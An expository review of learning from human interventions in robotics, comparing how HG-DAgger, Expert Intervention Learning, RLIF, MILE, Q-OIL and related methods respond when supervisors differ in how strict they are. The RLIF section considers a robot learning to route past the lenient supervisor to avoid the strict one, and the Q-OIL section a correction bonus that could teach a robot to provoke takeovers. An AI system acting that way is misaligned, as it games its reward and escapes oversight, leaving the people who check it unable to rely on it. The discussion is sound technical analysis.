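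This seems to contradict the finding that people are stricter with a competent robot, but people were making different decisions in the two cases. At the table, they chose whether to step in when the robot started to reach for an object, before it had made any visible mistake. They could only go by how likely it was to fail and how bad a failure would be, and a good record makes failure seem less likely. With the shape-sorting arm, people could see the movement going wrong and compare it with the robot's good record. A good record could therefore make people less likely to step in as a precaution but quicker to react once they see an error.

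The robots also differed in quality. The robot at the table never failed in these experiments, while the poor shape-sorting arm was heading for failure three times out of four. When failure is normal, people may stop seeing each one as a warning. The shape-sorting study compares good and poor robots without relating each person's trust to their corrections, so it does not show that trust itself makes people stricter.

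Attention could also explain some of the conflict. The shape-sorting participants had no other task to turn to if they trusted the arm. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students supervised a simulated robot collecting groceries while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. They interrupted the robot at a rate of 9.5%, compared with 17.3% in an earlier study without the second task. The two studies were separate, so the second task may not account for the whole difference.

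Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a formula for the probability that a student lets the robot carry on. When an obstacle blocks the robot's direct path to the object, it is

P(leave alone) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7))

T is trust on an 11-point scale, and G is engagement in the ball task from 0 to 10, estimated from how well the student has just tracked the ball. With T at 7 and G at 8.5, the student interrupts about 11% of the time. If trust falls to 4, the rate rises to 18%. If engagement falls to 5.5 instead, the rate rises to 29%, probably because a student neglecting the ball is watching the robot.

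Trust did not vary much in practice. The average trust rating was 7.4 after the robot succeeded and 6.6 after it failed, a difference that changes the predicted interruption rate by less than two percentage points. The coefficients are uncertain because there were so few participants, but attention appears to matter at least as much as trust.

Hospital supervisors usually have other work. If the robot has been reliable for months, B may look at the camera less often but be stricter about the errors B sees. B's log would then contain some bad passes that nobody stopped and some mild ones that B stopped at once. A learner that fits a single threshold to this log would probably treat B as inconsistent, even though B was strict throughout and did not see some of the passes.

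To separate these effects, researchers could give the same people a good robot and a poor one, show them identical errors from both, and record where they look. Without such an experiment, researchers modeling interventions should not assume that a good record always raises or always lowers a supervisor's threshold. They should log which version of the robot was running, how it had performed recently and whether the supervisor was watching.

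## What current algorithms learn when supervisors' thresholds differ

The main methods for learning from interventions do not use the supervisor's identity. They combine everyone's interventions into one dataset and train on it as though one person had been watching. The result depends on each supervisor's threshold, how often they work, and what they watch.

### One dataset from three supervisors

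Suppose A, B and C work the same number of shifts, watch similar passes and always step in when a pass scores above their threshold. One stops a pass that scores 4, two stop a pass that scores 6, and all three stop a pass that scores 9. If a learner sets the acceptable limit at the score above which more than half of them step in, the limit will be 5.

The hospital then changes the rota so that C works 60% of the shifts and A and B work 20% each. A pass that scores 6 is now stopped on only 40% of shifts, and the limit moves to 8. The robot may now pass people much more closely, although no watcher's threshold has changed. Averaging the thresholds would make the change smaller, from 5.3 to 6.4. Some randomness in when watchers step in would also make it smaller. With s set to 1, the halfway point moves to about 7.

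Pooling the records also makes supervisors look less consistent than they are. If each supervisor has an s of 1 and they work equal shifts, a single curve fitted to their combined record has an s of roughly 2.3, because the share of passes they stop rises slowly between 3 and 8. An engineer who saw only that curve might conclude that the supervisors were careless.

The problem is worse if the supervisors watch different places. Suppose A watches only the wards and C only the loading dock. A stops every pass that scores 6, and C stops none. The robot's sensors record where it is, so the learner learns to treat such a pass as bad on the wards and fine at the dock. An engineer might well believe this difference is real, since patients plausibly need more room than dock workers.

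The table shows how five methods use a pass that scores 6:

| Method | A is watching and stops it | C is watching and lets it go |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies A's correction | Ignores the pass |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Copies A's correction and marks the steps before it as bad | Marks the pass as good enough |
| RLIF | Gives a penalty of 1 to the step before the takeover | Gives no penalty |
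| MILE | Infers that A's action was much better than the robot's | Infers that C's action was not much better |
| Q-OIL | Gives A's correction a bonus | Gives no bonus |

In the experiments on these methods, each robot appears to have had only one supervisor, human or simulated. The effect of combining supervisors with different thresholds must therefore be deduced from the training rules, except where an experiment measured something similar.

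### HG-DAgger

HG-DAgger, from 2018, trains only on corrections, so a supervisor's threshold affects which situations enter the training data but not how the robot should act in them. When C allows a pass without intervening, HG-DAgger records nothing that could contradict A's corrections. If A and C would steer the same way after taking over, their data do not conflict.

The threshold does affect who supplies the examples. Suppose that 20% of passes score above 3, 10% above 5 and 2% above 8, and that C works 60% of the shifts and A and B work 20% each. Out of 1,000 passes, A corrects 40 of 200, B corrects 20 of 200 and C corrects 12 of 600. C watches 60% of the passes but supplies only a sixth of the corrections. HG-DAgger therefore learns mostly from A under the same rota that moved the halfway limit to C's threshold.

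C's few corrections would also be emergency manoeuvres, and a robot can copy these perfectly without learning to avoid the situations that require them. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which a robot can turn left into a bad area or right to avoid it. The expert takes over only in the bad area and shows the way out. A robot that always turns left and then copies the expert's way out matches every demonstration, yet the expert has to step in every time.

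They saw something similar on their model car. HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of expert driving before the car stopped colliding in a right turn, compared with 311 for their own method, but its steering was about 60% jerkier. They attribute the jerkiness to a dataset made up largely of jerky recoveries. Corrections from lenient supervisors would probably make the steering even jerkier.

HG-DAgger also derives a safety limit from the interventions. It trains several copies of the policy and measures "doubt" by how much their proposed actions vary. It logs the doubt at each takeover and sets the limit to the average of the last quarter of these values. Kelly and colleagues chose the last quarter because it comes from later policies, which most resemble the finished one.

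In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, cars that started in situations where doubt was below the limit collided about 12 times less often per metre than cars that started above it, and left the road about 20 times less often. Raising the limit by a fairly small factor made their risk map show dangerous areas as safe, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

With several supervisors, the limit depends heavily on who intervened most recently. Suppose that doubt is typically 0.3 when A intervenes, 0.5 when B does and 0.8 when C does. If the last 18 of the hospital's 72 interventions include 10 by A, 5 by B and 3 by C, the limit is 0.44. If C made all 18, the limit is 0.8. Kelly and colleagues' experiment suggests that a change of this size would matter, though they changed the limit by hand, not by changing supervisors.

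### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues' method also learns from the behaviour that the supervisor allows. It gives each action a score, with higher meaning worse, and uses a fixed line L to separate good enough from bad. Training then applies three rules:

- An action that the supervisor allowed should score no more than L. If it scores more, the penalty is the excess, max(0, score − L).
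- An action shortly before a takeover should score more than L. If it scores less, the penalty is the shortfall, max(0, L − score).
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action should score lower than the alternatives.

Unlike HG-DAgger, this method receives contradictory labels from a mixed team. On a pass with an error score of 6, A and B intervene, which pushes the learned score above L, but C does not, which pushes it to L or below. For that pass alone, the total penalty is lowest when the learned score is exactly L, however many supervisors are on each side.

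The same is true of a pass at 4, which only A stops, and a pass at 7, which only C allows. The first two rules therefore push every disputed pass towards the same learned score, even though all three supervisors agree that 7 is worse than 4. In practice, the scores would not all end up exactly at L, because the learned scores of similar passes influence each other and the starting weights matter.

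Spencer and colleagues defined "shortly before" in the second rule as the last 15 steps. Suppose the error score of a pass rises by 1 every five steps. When A steps in at 3, the last 15 steps cover scores from 0 to 3, and all of them count as bad. When C steps in at 8, they cover scores from 5 to 8, and everything earlier counts as good enough. The rule therefore labels a step that scores 1 on A's shift as bad and a step that scores 4 on C's shift as good enough. In their work on delayed interventions, Zhu and colleagues try to find where the trouble began instead of using a fixed number of steps.

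Spencer and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold with one simulated expert at a time. They tested five thresholds, from strict to lenient, and compared driving errors after 200 time steps. A threshold in the middle worked best. The strict expert had to drive more and kept the car from making the varied mistakes that would have sped up its learning, while the lenient expert gave it too little feedback.

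Spencer and colleagues' experiment with an inconsistent expert is closer to the case of a mixed team. In a racing game, they used a neural network as the expert, and it often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. Both HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. They found that the training no longer had a single best solution, so the result depended heavily on the starting weights.

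A log that mixes A, B and C without their names would look much like the record of one inconsistent expert. The comparison is imperfect because the network also supplied the corrections, so its poor driving may explain some of the lost performance. Spencer and colleagues left differences between experts to future work.

### RLIF

In 2023, Luo and colleagues dropped the assumption that corrections are good. Their method, RLIF, gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. It then uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy with the highest total reward, which is the one that leads to the fewest takeovers.

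In their analysis, the supervisor usually steps in when the robot's action is worse than their own by more than δ, measured in Q-value. They prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ (shortfall of the supervisor) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the share of situations in which the robot and the supervisor act differently, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much future reward counts. (The full result measures the supervisor's shortfall in acting and in judging the robot separately, and uses the smaller one.) With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the last term is 10δ, so small tolerated errors can add up, and the guarantee is weaker when the supervisor is more lenient.

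The formula has one δ, so it does not directly cover a team of supervisors. But RLIF trains a policy to eliminate interventions, which requires satisfying the strictest supervisor if any of them might be watching. If the hospital robot can keep every pass at 3 or below, RLIF should push it to A's standard even if A works only 20% of the shifts. A's penalties would be rare, though, so the robot might take a long time to learn from them.

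In a crowded corridor, a robot may be unable to satisfy A. Suppose that it must choose between a route with two passes at 6 and a route with one pass at 9. The expected penalties, ignoring the discount, are:

| Who is watching | Two passes at 6 | One pass at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally | 1.33 | 1 |
| C for 60% of shifts, A and B for 20% each | 0.8 | 1 |

With equal shifts, the robot learns to prefer the near-collision, because RLIF counts every takeover the same, however serious the error. In this example, the more lenient rota leads to the better choice.

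If supervisors watch different places, the robot may learn to seek out the lenient supervisor. With A on the wards and C at the dock, a robot that can choose its route will get fewer penalties by going through the dock, so it would learn to avoid A rather than to drive better.

A mixed team can also teach the robot more of the ranking than B alone. B alone would give a penalty of either 0 or 1, so passes at 6 and 9 would look equally bad. With equal shifts assigned at random, the average penalty rises from 0 to a third, then two thirds, then 1 as passes get worse.

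In simulations, Luo and colleagues varied how well the supervisor acted and how well it judged the robot. The supervisor stepped in about 95% of the time when the robot's action was worth less than about 97% of the supervisor's own. RLIF could learn well from a supervisor that acted poorly but judged well. On a walking task, with a supervisor that reached only about 20% of the reference score, RLIF reached 103%, compared with 12% for HG-DAgger. When the same supervisor judged the robot badly, RLIF reached only 34%.

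Although the second result concerns poor judgement rather than high tolerance, it shows how much RLIF depends on the decision to step in, which is where differences in tolerance appear. On a real robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials, but the experiment with human interventions does not compare supervisors.

Later methods have combined corrections with reinforcement learning in other ways. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) presents a method for machines such as delivery robots. The method learns during operation, without a separate reward or any pretraining. It is meant for machines like the hospital robot, and the choice of supervisor would matter a great deal because there is no separate reward.

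### MILE

MILE, from 2025, uses the probit model introduced earlier. For a supervisor who would take action a in situation s, Korkmaz and Bıyık give the probability as

P(step in) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected Q of the robot's action − c)

As before, c stands for the effort of intervening. One value applies to everybody.

The formula needs Q-values, which the robot does not have. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions more often, and that the difference between two actions' Q-values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. An action whose Q-value is higher by 2 is then e², or about 7, times as likely. This assumption lets them replace the Q-values with the policy's own probabilities.

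One neural network learns the policy and another learns what the supervisor expects the robot to do. Training gives equal weight to predicting when the supervisor steps in and to reproducing what they do next. Both goals shape the policy, so a wrong explanation of why a supervisor stepped in when they did can change how the robot acts.

Using a single c leads to such wrong explanations when thresholds differ. In the hospital example, setting c to 5 and s to 1 gives everyone B's threshold. The formula can then account for A's strictness only by making the passes on A's shifts look 2 points worse than they were, and for C's leniency only by making the passes on C's shifts look 3 points better. A pass at 6 therefore looks like an 8 if A was watching and a 3 if C was.

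How much this distorts the results depends on which supervisor watches which passes. If each supervisor sees a random mixture, passes at 4, 6 and 9 look like 4.6, 5.3 and 6.6. They stay in the right order, but the differences shrink. If A sees the passes at 4 and C sees those at 6, the passes at 4 look like 6 and those at 6 look like 3, which reverses their order.

Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task, from 3 for a simulated lunar lander to 150 for pressing a button, and adjusted the spread of the curve between 1 and 200. In simulation, they chose c to keep interventions below 30%. These settings mainly reflect the scale of the policy's probabilities and do not measure anyone's tolerance.

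MILE did better than HG-DAgger and RLIF on most of the simulated tasks, but the simulated supervisors followed the same formula that MILE assumes, so it was important to test it with people. Korkmaz and Bıyık had 10 participants supervise a robot arm that was trying to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. In one experiment, each participant supervised five attempts before the robot was retrained. In the other, they supervised two attempts in each of five rounds, and the robot learned after every round.

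Korkmaz and Bıyık did not tell participants how often to step in, and participants did so about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted these interventions better than either an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted the person would not step in. Most participants rated MILE's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

This is reasonable evidence that the formula captures something about real interventions. But the robot was trained separately on each participant's data, and the reported results are averages across participants, so the study does not show whether a single value of c suited all 10 people or what would happen if one robot learned from all of them.

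### Q-OIL

Q-OIL (2026) treats interventions as suggestions about what to try. The robot also receives a task reward, which it earned in the experiments by succeeding. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus to every action the supervisor takes while in control, and do not penalize the robot's actions before the intervention.

A simple bonus for corrections might teach the robot to provoke takeovers. Reinforcement learning values an action partly by what it leads to, so squeezing past a patient would get a higher value if A's rewarded correction usually followed.

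Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics, networks that estimate Q-values. One learns only from the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, values an action as

task reward + bonus if the supervisor took the action + γ × (future value according to the first critic)

The bonus therefore raises the value of the correction without raising the value of the squeeze that led to it. In simulation, success was stable over a 50-fold range of bonus sizes with both critics, but fell as the bonus grew with only one. The policy also imitates the corrections directly, with a small weight.

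In a team with mixed thresholds, the supervisors who tolerate less error give more of the bonuses. A corrects far more passes than C, so A's way of driving gets more bonuses. C's leniency does little harm, because Q-OIL does not treat inaction as approval.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself because interventions become rare as the robot improves. This may take a long time with a strict supervisor like A, who will keep correcting passes at 4 even if the deliveries succeed. Old corrections also stay in the training data. If 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps were corrections, the robot would need 90,000 more steps without a correction to bring their share down to 2%.

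The task reward protects Q-OIL from the supervisors' differences only if it covers what they care about. If the hospital rewards the robot for delivering medicines but not for keeping its distance, a delivery with a pass at 7 earns the same reward as one with a pass at 2. Only corrections then show the robot that distance matters, and C doesn't correct a pass at 7.

In the four-person simulator study, Q-OIL succeeded more often than all five alternatives, and RLIF failed to learn in the time available. On three tasks with a real robot arm, supervised by one person, Q-OIL succeeded 10–50% more often than the alternatives with almost 30% less human effort.

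Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve two-armed robots that already had a general-purpose policy. With Q-OIL, the robots put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while they never succeeded with the best alternative. They poured coffee beans into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL, compared with 3 for the alternative.

The Q-OIL paper describes the method as robust to diverse users. The evidence for this is limited because each robot in the study appears to have had only one supervisor. The study suggests that Q-OIL works with different people, but not that one robot can learn from several people who disagree about when to step in.

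### Robots that learn when to ask

In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to call for help. But some of these methods copy the criterion for calling from a person's behaviour, or use that behaviour to adjust it, so the person's tolerance for error can still influence when the robot calls.

AIM (Cai et al., 2025) begins with one or two runs in which the supervisor takes over at will. It then trains a network to predict where the supervisor would object. The training target is −1 for the supervisor's action and +1 for the robot's action in the same situation, if the two actions differ by more than a cut-off. The robot asks for help when the network's output is high.

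Only the first few runs show when the supervisor chooses to step in, so it matters who supervises them. The initial cut-off is the average difference between the robot's actions and the supervisor's in the recorded corrections. Supervisor C steps in only when things have gone badly wrong, so C's actions will probably differ a lot from the robot's and produce a high cut-off. The robot would then classify fewer of its actions as objectionable and take back control sooner after asking for help.

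How often the robot asks for help depends more on the engineer than on the supervisor. In AIM, Cai and colleagues set the limit for asking so that 5% of outputs, measured on the robot's own past situations, exceed it. That percentage is the same whether A or C supervised the first runs. AIM can therefore learn where a person objects without learning how much error they accept.

In a driving simulator, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of test runs, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger, with the same limit on the expert's time for each method. The experts were neural networks that stepped in whenever their action differed enough from the robot's. AIM is based on the assumption that supervisors step in this way, and Cai and colleagues did not test AIM with people.

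Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, adjust the robot's threshold for asking after each intervention. The robot compares its internal representation of the scene with those from successful demonstrations and asks for help when the difference is too large. The expert then finishes the task. If the expert's first actions undo what the robot just did, the robot probably asked too late. If the robot would have done much the same as the expert, it probably asked too early. The update is

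new threshold = old threshold × e^(−k) if the robot asked too late, or × e^k if it asked too early

where k sets the size of the adjustment. If neither sign is clear, the threshold stays the same.

A and C could push this threshold in opposite directions, so it would keep changing with the rota and never settle. When the robot asks for a takeover near a patient, A might back it away, while C might carry on much as the robot would have. With k at 0.1, five such reversals on A's shift lower the threshold by 39%. C then starts the next shift with a robot that asks too early by C's standard, and must agree with it five times to undo the change.

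TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate after training in 13 of 15 simulated settings. A program that could complete the task replaced the human expert, so these results don't show how the threshold would respond to several people.

Zhao and colleagues compared six fixed times for an expert to take over in a drawer task, training on the same number of expert actions for each. The robot succeeded in 42% of attempts after training on immediate takeovers, and in 78% after training on takeovers at step 80. After an early takeover, many of the expert's actions show the robot things it can already do, while late takeovers can miss part of what it needs to learn. Like Spencer and colleagues' experiment with different thresholds, this suggests that in human-gated learning, neither the strictest nor the most lenient supervisor necessarily provides the most useful corrections.

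## What data are needed to tell tolerance from preference

Better data can help an engineer tell whether a supervisor intervened because the pass was bad or because the supervisor is strict, but some ambiguity remains no matter how long the log is. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely.

### What intervention rates determine

In the formula P(step in) = Φ((x − t_i)/s), adding 10 to every error score x and every threshold t_i leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling the scores, the thresholds and the noise s together also leaves them unchanged. We can therefore use a log of interventions to estimate how far B's threshold lies from C's in units of noise, but not to establish that B's threshold is 5.

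Suppose that s is 2 and that B and C each watch many passes that score 6. B steps in on 69% of them and C on 16%. The inverse of Φ turns these rates back into the numbers that produced them, 0.5 and −1.0. Subtracting one from the other gives

0.5 − (−1.0) = (6 − 5)/2 − (6 − 8)/2 = (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5

The score of 6 cancels out. An engineer who had no idea how bad these passes were would still find that C's threshold is 1.5 noise units above B's, which is 3 points if s is 2. Passes with other scores give the same answer:

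| Score of the pass | B steps in | C steps in | Gap in percentage points | Gap in noise units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 2% | 29 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 69% | 16% | 53 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 98% | 69% | 29 | 1.5 |

The same subtraction also compares passes. B's rates on passes at 4 and 6 correspond to −0.5 and 0.5, so passes at 6 are one noise unit worse than passes at 4.

The estimated gap between B and C would have a margin of error of about 0.4 noise units with 100 passes each at a score of 6, and twice that with 25 passes each.

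The calculation works only because supervisors are a little inconsistent. If B stopped every pass above 5 and none below it, every rate would be 0% or 100%, and the log would show the order of the thresholds but not the distance between them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same point about people choosing between two behaviours, where perfectly consistent choices reveal which behaviour is better and only noise in the choices reveals by how much. According to the paper, such results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the supervisors' errors did not follow a bell curve, the figure of 1.5 would be somewhat wrong, though B would still come out stricter than C.

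### Where the calculation fails

The score cancels only if B and C watch comparable passes. Suppose instead that B watches only the wards and stops 69% of passes, while C watches only the loading dock and stops 16%. Three explanations predict this same log. The passes may be equally bad in both places, with C more lenient by 1.5 noise units. B and C may have the same threshold, with dock passes milder by 1.5 units. C may even be stricter than B by one unit, if dock passes are milder by 2.5.

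If A works both on the wards and at the dock, A's record shows how ward passes compare with dock passes, so the engineer can compare B with C. This assumes A applies the same threshold in both places.

Unequal noise causes a different error. Suppose that C watches on a small phone screen and has an s of 4, while B's is still 2. An engineer who assumes that they are equally consistent would get these results:

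| Score of the pass | B steps in | C steps in | Apparent gap in noise units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 2.3% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| 6 | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| 9 | 98% | 60% | 1.75 |

C looks stricter than B, equally strict or more lenient, depending on the passes. Allison (1999) warned sociologists about the same problem in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. If one group's outcomes contain more unexplained variation than another's, a cause can appear to affect the groups differently even when its effect is the same.

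The engineer can solve this problem by using passes with several different scores. If the engineer plots C's inverse normal values against B's, the points fall on a straight line. Its slope is B's noise divided by C's, here 0.5, and it crosses C's axis at −0.75. C's threshold is therefore 0.75 of C's noise units above B's, which is again 3 points. Two different scores are enough to draw the line, but the engineer needs at least a third to check whether it is straight.

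### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals have long separated strictness from skill. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well a person can tell a signal from its absence, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before responding. Both come from two rates. For a supervisor, the hit rate H is the share of bad passes stopped, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable passes stopped. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the usual formulas, in which z is the inverse of Φ:

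sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose that bad passes score 8, acceptable ones score 4 and s is 2 for everyone:

| | Bad passes stopped | Acceptable passes stopped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

B and C are equally good at telling the passes apart. Their criteria differ by 1.5, the same gap as before.

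People who monitor a screen for rare events catch fewer of them as time passes. Their attention may be failing, or they may have become more reluctant to respond, and the hit rate alone cannot show which. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise vigilance research for relying on this measure, from which researchers have usually concluded that attention is failing.

Suppose C's hit rate falls from 50% to 31% during a long shift. If C's false-alarm rate also falls, from 2.3% to 0.6%, C has become more lenient. If the false-alarm rate rises to 6.7%, C has become worse at telling good passes from bad. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that false alarms that start near zero have no room to fall, which makes the two explanations hard to distinguish. For example, in 100 acceptable passes, C would stop about two before becoming more lenient and one or none afterwards.

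When a supervisor has no false alarms, z(F) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of stops and 1 to the number of acceptable passes. The corrected z(F) is −2.3 if C stopped none of 50 acceptable passes and −3.1 if C stopped none of 500. A supervisor who never stops an acceptable pass therefore seems more lenient as the record gets longer.

Signal detection theory also requires knowing which passes were bad. Experimenters know which trials contain a signal because they choose the signals, but in the hospital, once B stops a pass, nobody sees how it would have ended.

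### Strict and lenient examiners

Examination boards have to estimate how strict their examiners are without knowing the right mark for any candidate. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) studied a British clinical examination for physicians in which two examiners watch each encounter and mark it independently. Both examiners see the same encounter, so if one consistently gives lower marks, the difference comes from the examiners.

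They used the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the candidates, the tasks and the examiners together on one scale:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − difficulty of the task − stringency of the examiner − height of step k

P_k is the probability that the examiner gives mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the mark just below it. For a supervisor who can only step in or not, and with no separate tasks, the model reduces to

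log(P / (1 − P)) = x − t_i

This is nearly the same as the earlier formula, but its S-shaped curve is slightly different and its noise level is fixed for everyone. On its scale, the gap between B and C is about 2.5. The labels in examination software can mislead an engineer, because a "stringent" examiner is one who rarely gives high marks. If the engineer enters a stop as the higher mark, the software will list C, the most lenient supervisor, as the most stringent, because C has a high threshold and rarely steps in.

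McManus and colleagues analysed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. Examiners accounted for 12% of the variation that their model attributed to candidates, tasks and examiners, and candidates accounted for 87%. Correcting for examiners' stringency would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates. Stringency roughly followed a bell curve, so examiners did not divide into strict and lenient types.

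The model can compare two examiners who never worked together only if a chain of other examiners connects them, as when both have worked with a third. When McManus and colleagues used only the last two of nine rounds of the examination, the examiners fell into 19 unconnected groups. In each of the three sets of three rounds they tried, all the examiners were connected.

*Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* describes a way to create these links deliberately. Eight groups of examiners in an examination held at several sites also scored a common set of videos. Before adjustment, the groups' average scores ranged from 20.2 to 21.4, and group 5 looked the strictest. After adjustment, group 3 was the strictest, and scores for a student of the same ability ranged from 20.3 to 22.1, so the raw averages had understated the differences between groups by more than a third.

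A small shared set of items can connect thousands of raters. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses data from 11,143 people who judged how hateful 50,070 online comments were. The common scale was built on 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each. Sachdeva and Boudol then compared this human scale with one estimated from language models' ratings. They could compare only the distances between items, and had to shift one scale until the two agreed on a chosen item, because of the same free constant that prevents us from knowing B's true threshold.

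The examination data also suggest how many judgements each person must make. The standard error of an examiner's stringency was 0.19 after 50 candidates, 0.13 after 100 and 0.07 after 400, while the standard deviation of stringency across examiners was 0.33. Fifty judgements would therefore give only a rough estimate of an examiner's stringency. That would easily be enough to tell B from C, but real supervisors may differ less than these two.

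The standard model treats all raters as equally consistent, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026). That assumption failed when C used a phone. Many versions also assume that a rater is equally severe with everyone and stays that way throughout a session. Newer versions relax some of these assumptions, but they need more data because they have more quantities to estimate.

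*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds that severity can drift and needs monitoring. McManus and colleagues estimated examiners' severity separately for earlier and later rounds, with different candidates and pairings. Among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.60. This is evidence that severity partly persists over months or years. The single-session driving experiments could not provide such evidence, but marking a candidate is a different task from stopping a robot.

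### Why behaviour alone is not enough

These models all assume that supervisors share one error score and differ in the score at which they intervene. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

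"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. So when C lets a pass at 6 go, C may find it acceptable, may object to it but react too slowly, or may even want near-collisions but be very bad at causing them.

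Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the last one, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner makes the program only slightly longer. Some useless explanations are among the simplest, such as that C wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that C wants to do exactly what C does. They also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of a person's biases needs a longer program than these. They conclude that an observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they fall short of it.

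For the hospital, it is enough to assume that all supervisors share one error score, that a higher score makes each of them more likely to step in, and that they differ only in their thresholds and noise. This assumption leaves two unknown numbers for each person, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to be any function. The assumption can also be partly tested, because the gap between B and C should be the same on every kind of pass.

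Even if the assumption holds, a mistake that all the supervisors make becomes part of the estimated score. If none of them notices when the robot blocks a fire door, blocking it will count as faultless. The threshold also still combines tolerance with effort, delay and trust, and the engineer needs other kinds of data to separate them.

### Collecting the data

The easiest step is to record who was supervising, which adds only one field to the log. However, staff may step in more often if they think the hospital is grading them. Identifying supervisors by code and keeping the codes separate from personnel records should reduce this problem. The codes do not help tell tolerance from preference if each supervisor always watches the same place.

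The hospital should therefore assign supervisors to shifts and places at random, although everyone must then learn every area and the rota becomes less convenient. Random assignment makes the passes comparable on average, so the engineer can put the thresholds in order. But if each pass has only one watcher, the estimated distance between thresholds will be wrong, because differences between passes look like noise. Suppose the scores vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and s is also 2. B would stop 64% of passes and C 24%, which gives a gap of 1.1 units instead of 1.5.

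Replaying the same recordings to several supervisors, as in the tunnel study, removes this error. It also makes it possible to compare supervisors who never share a shift. Forty clips of 30 seconds take each person 20 minutes. The most useful clips are ones that some supervisors stop and others do not, since everybody responds the same way to a faultless pass or a collision.

Showing ten of the clips twice adds five minutes and measures each supervisor's noise. A supervisor will make the same decision both times in 73% of cases when a pass is one noise unit above their threshold, and in 96% when it is two units above. The repeats should come days or weeks later, or people may remember what they did. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* used repeated judgements and found that observers agreed with themselves more than with one another. The main weakness of replays is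 that no patient is at risk, so supervisors may be more relaxed, or quicker to press a button that does nothing. The engineer should therefore check the order of the supervisors' thresholds against the live log.

The log must also include the passes that nobody stopped, because the rate of stops can't be calculated from the stops alone. This requires more storage, and in a hospital it means keeping video of patients. The log should also show whether the supervisor had the camera view open.

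When a supervisor stops a pass, the data don't show how it would have ended, so some runs without any supervisor are useful too. Zhu and colleagues added such runs to their training data for a simulated motorway. With them, 34% of test runs ended in a crash or in leaving the road, compared with 50% without them. The hospital could do unsupervised runs only in a simulator or an empty corridor.

After a pass, the supervisor can take a few seconds to rate how serious the error was. Careful ratings seem to be worth the effort. Zhu and colleagues asked their expert to grade the delay of each intervention on a four-level scale. When they replaced these grades with the level they had told the expert to aim for, the share of failed runs rose from 34% to 58%. But people tend to justify what they have just done, so a supervisor who stopped a pass will probably rate the error as serious. Supervisors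 also differ in how strictly they rate, so the same error may get a 7 from A and a 5 from C. The hospital should therefore also ask for ratings of some passes that nobody stopped, and use a Rasch model to correct for differences in strictness.

A second question could be whether the supervisor stepped in early, late or at the right time, which Jiang and colleagues asked their participants after each tunnel. If C often answers "late", part of C's high threshold is probably due to delay.

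Side-by-side comparisons avoid the threshold altogether. The supervisor watches two clips and says which is worse. If the perceived scores have independent errors of the same size s, the probability of choosing the first is

P(first is worse) = Φ((x₁ − x₂) / (s√2))

For passes at 6 and 4, with s at 2, this is 76% for A, B and C alike. If C consistently chooses the pass at 4, C has a different preference, because a higher tolerance cannot explain the choice. Comparing ward clips with dock clips also puts both places on one scale.

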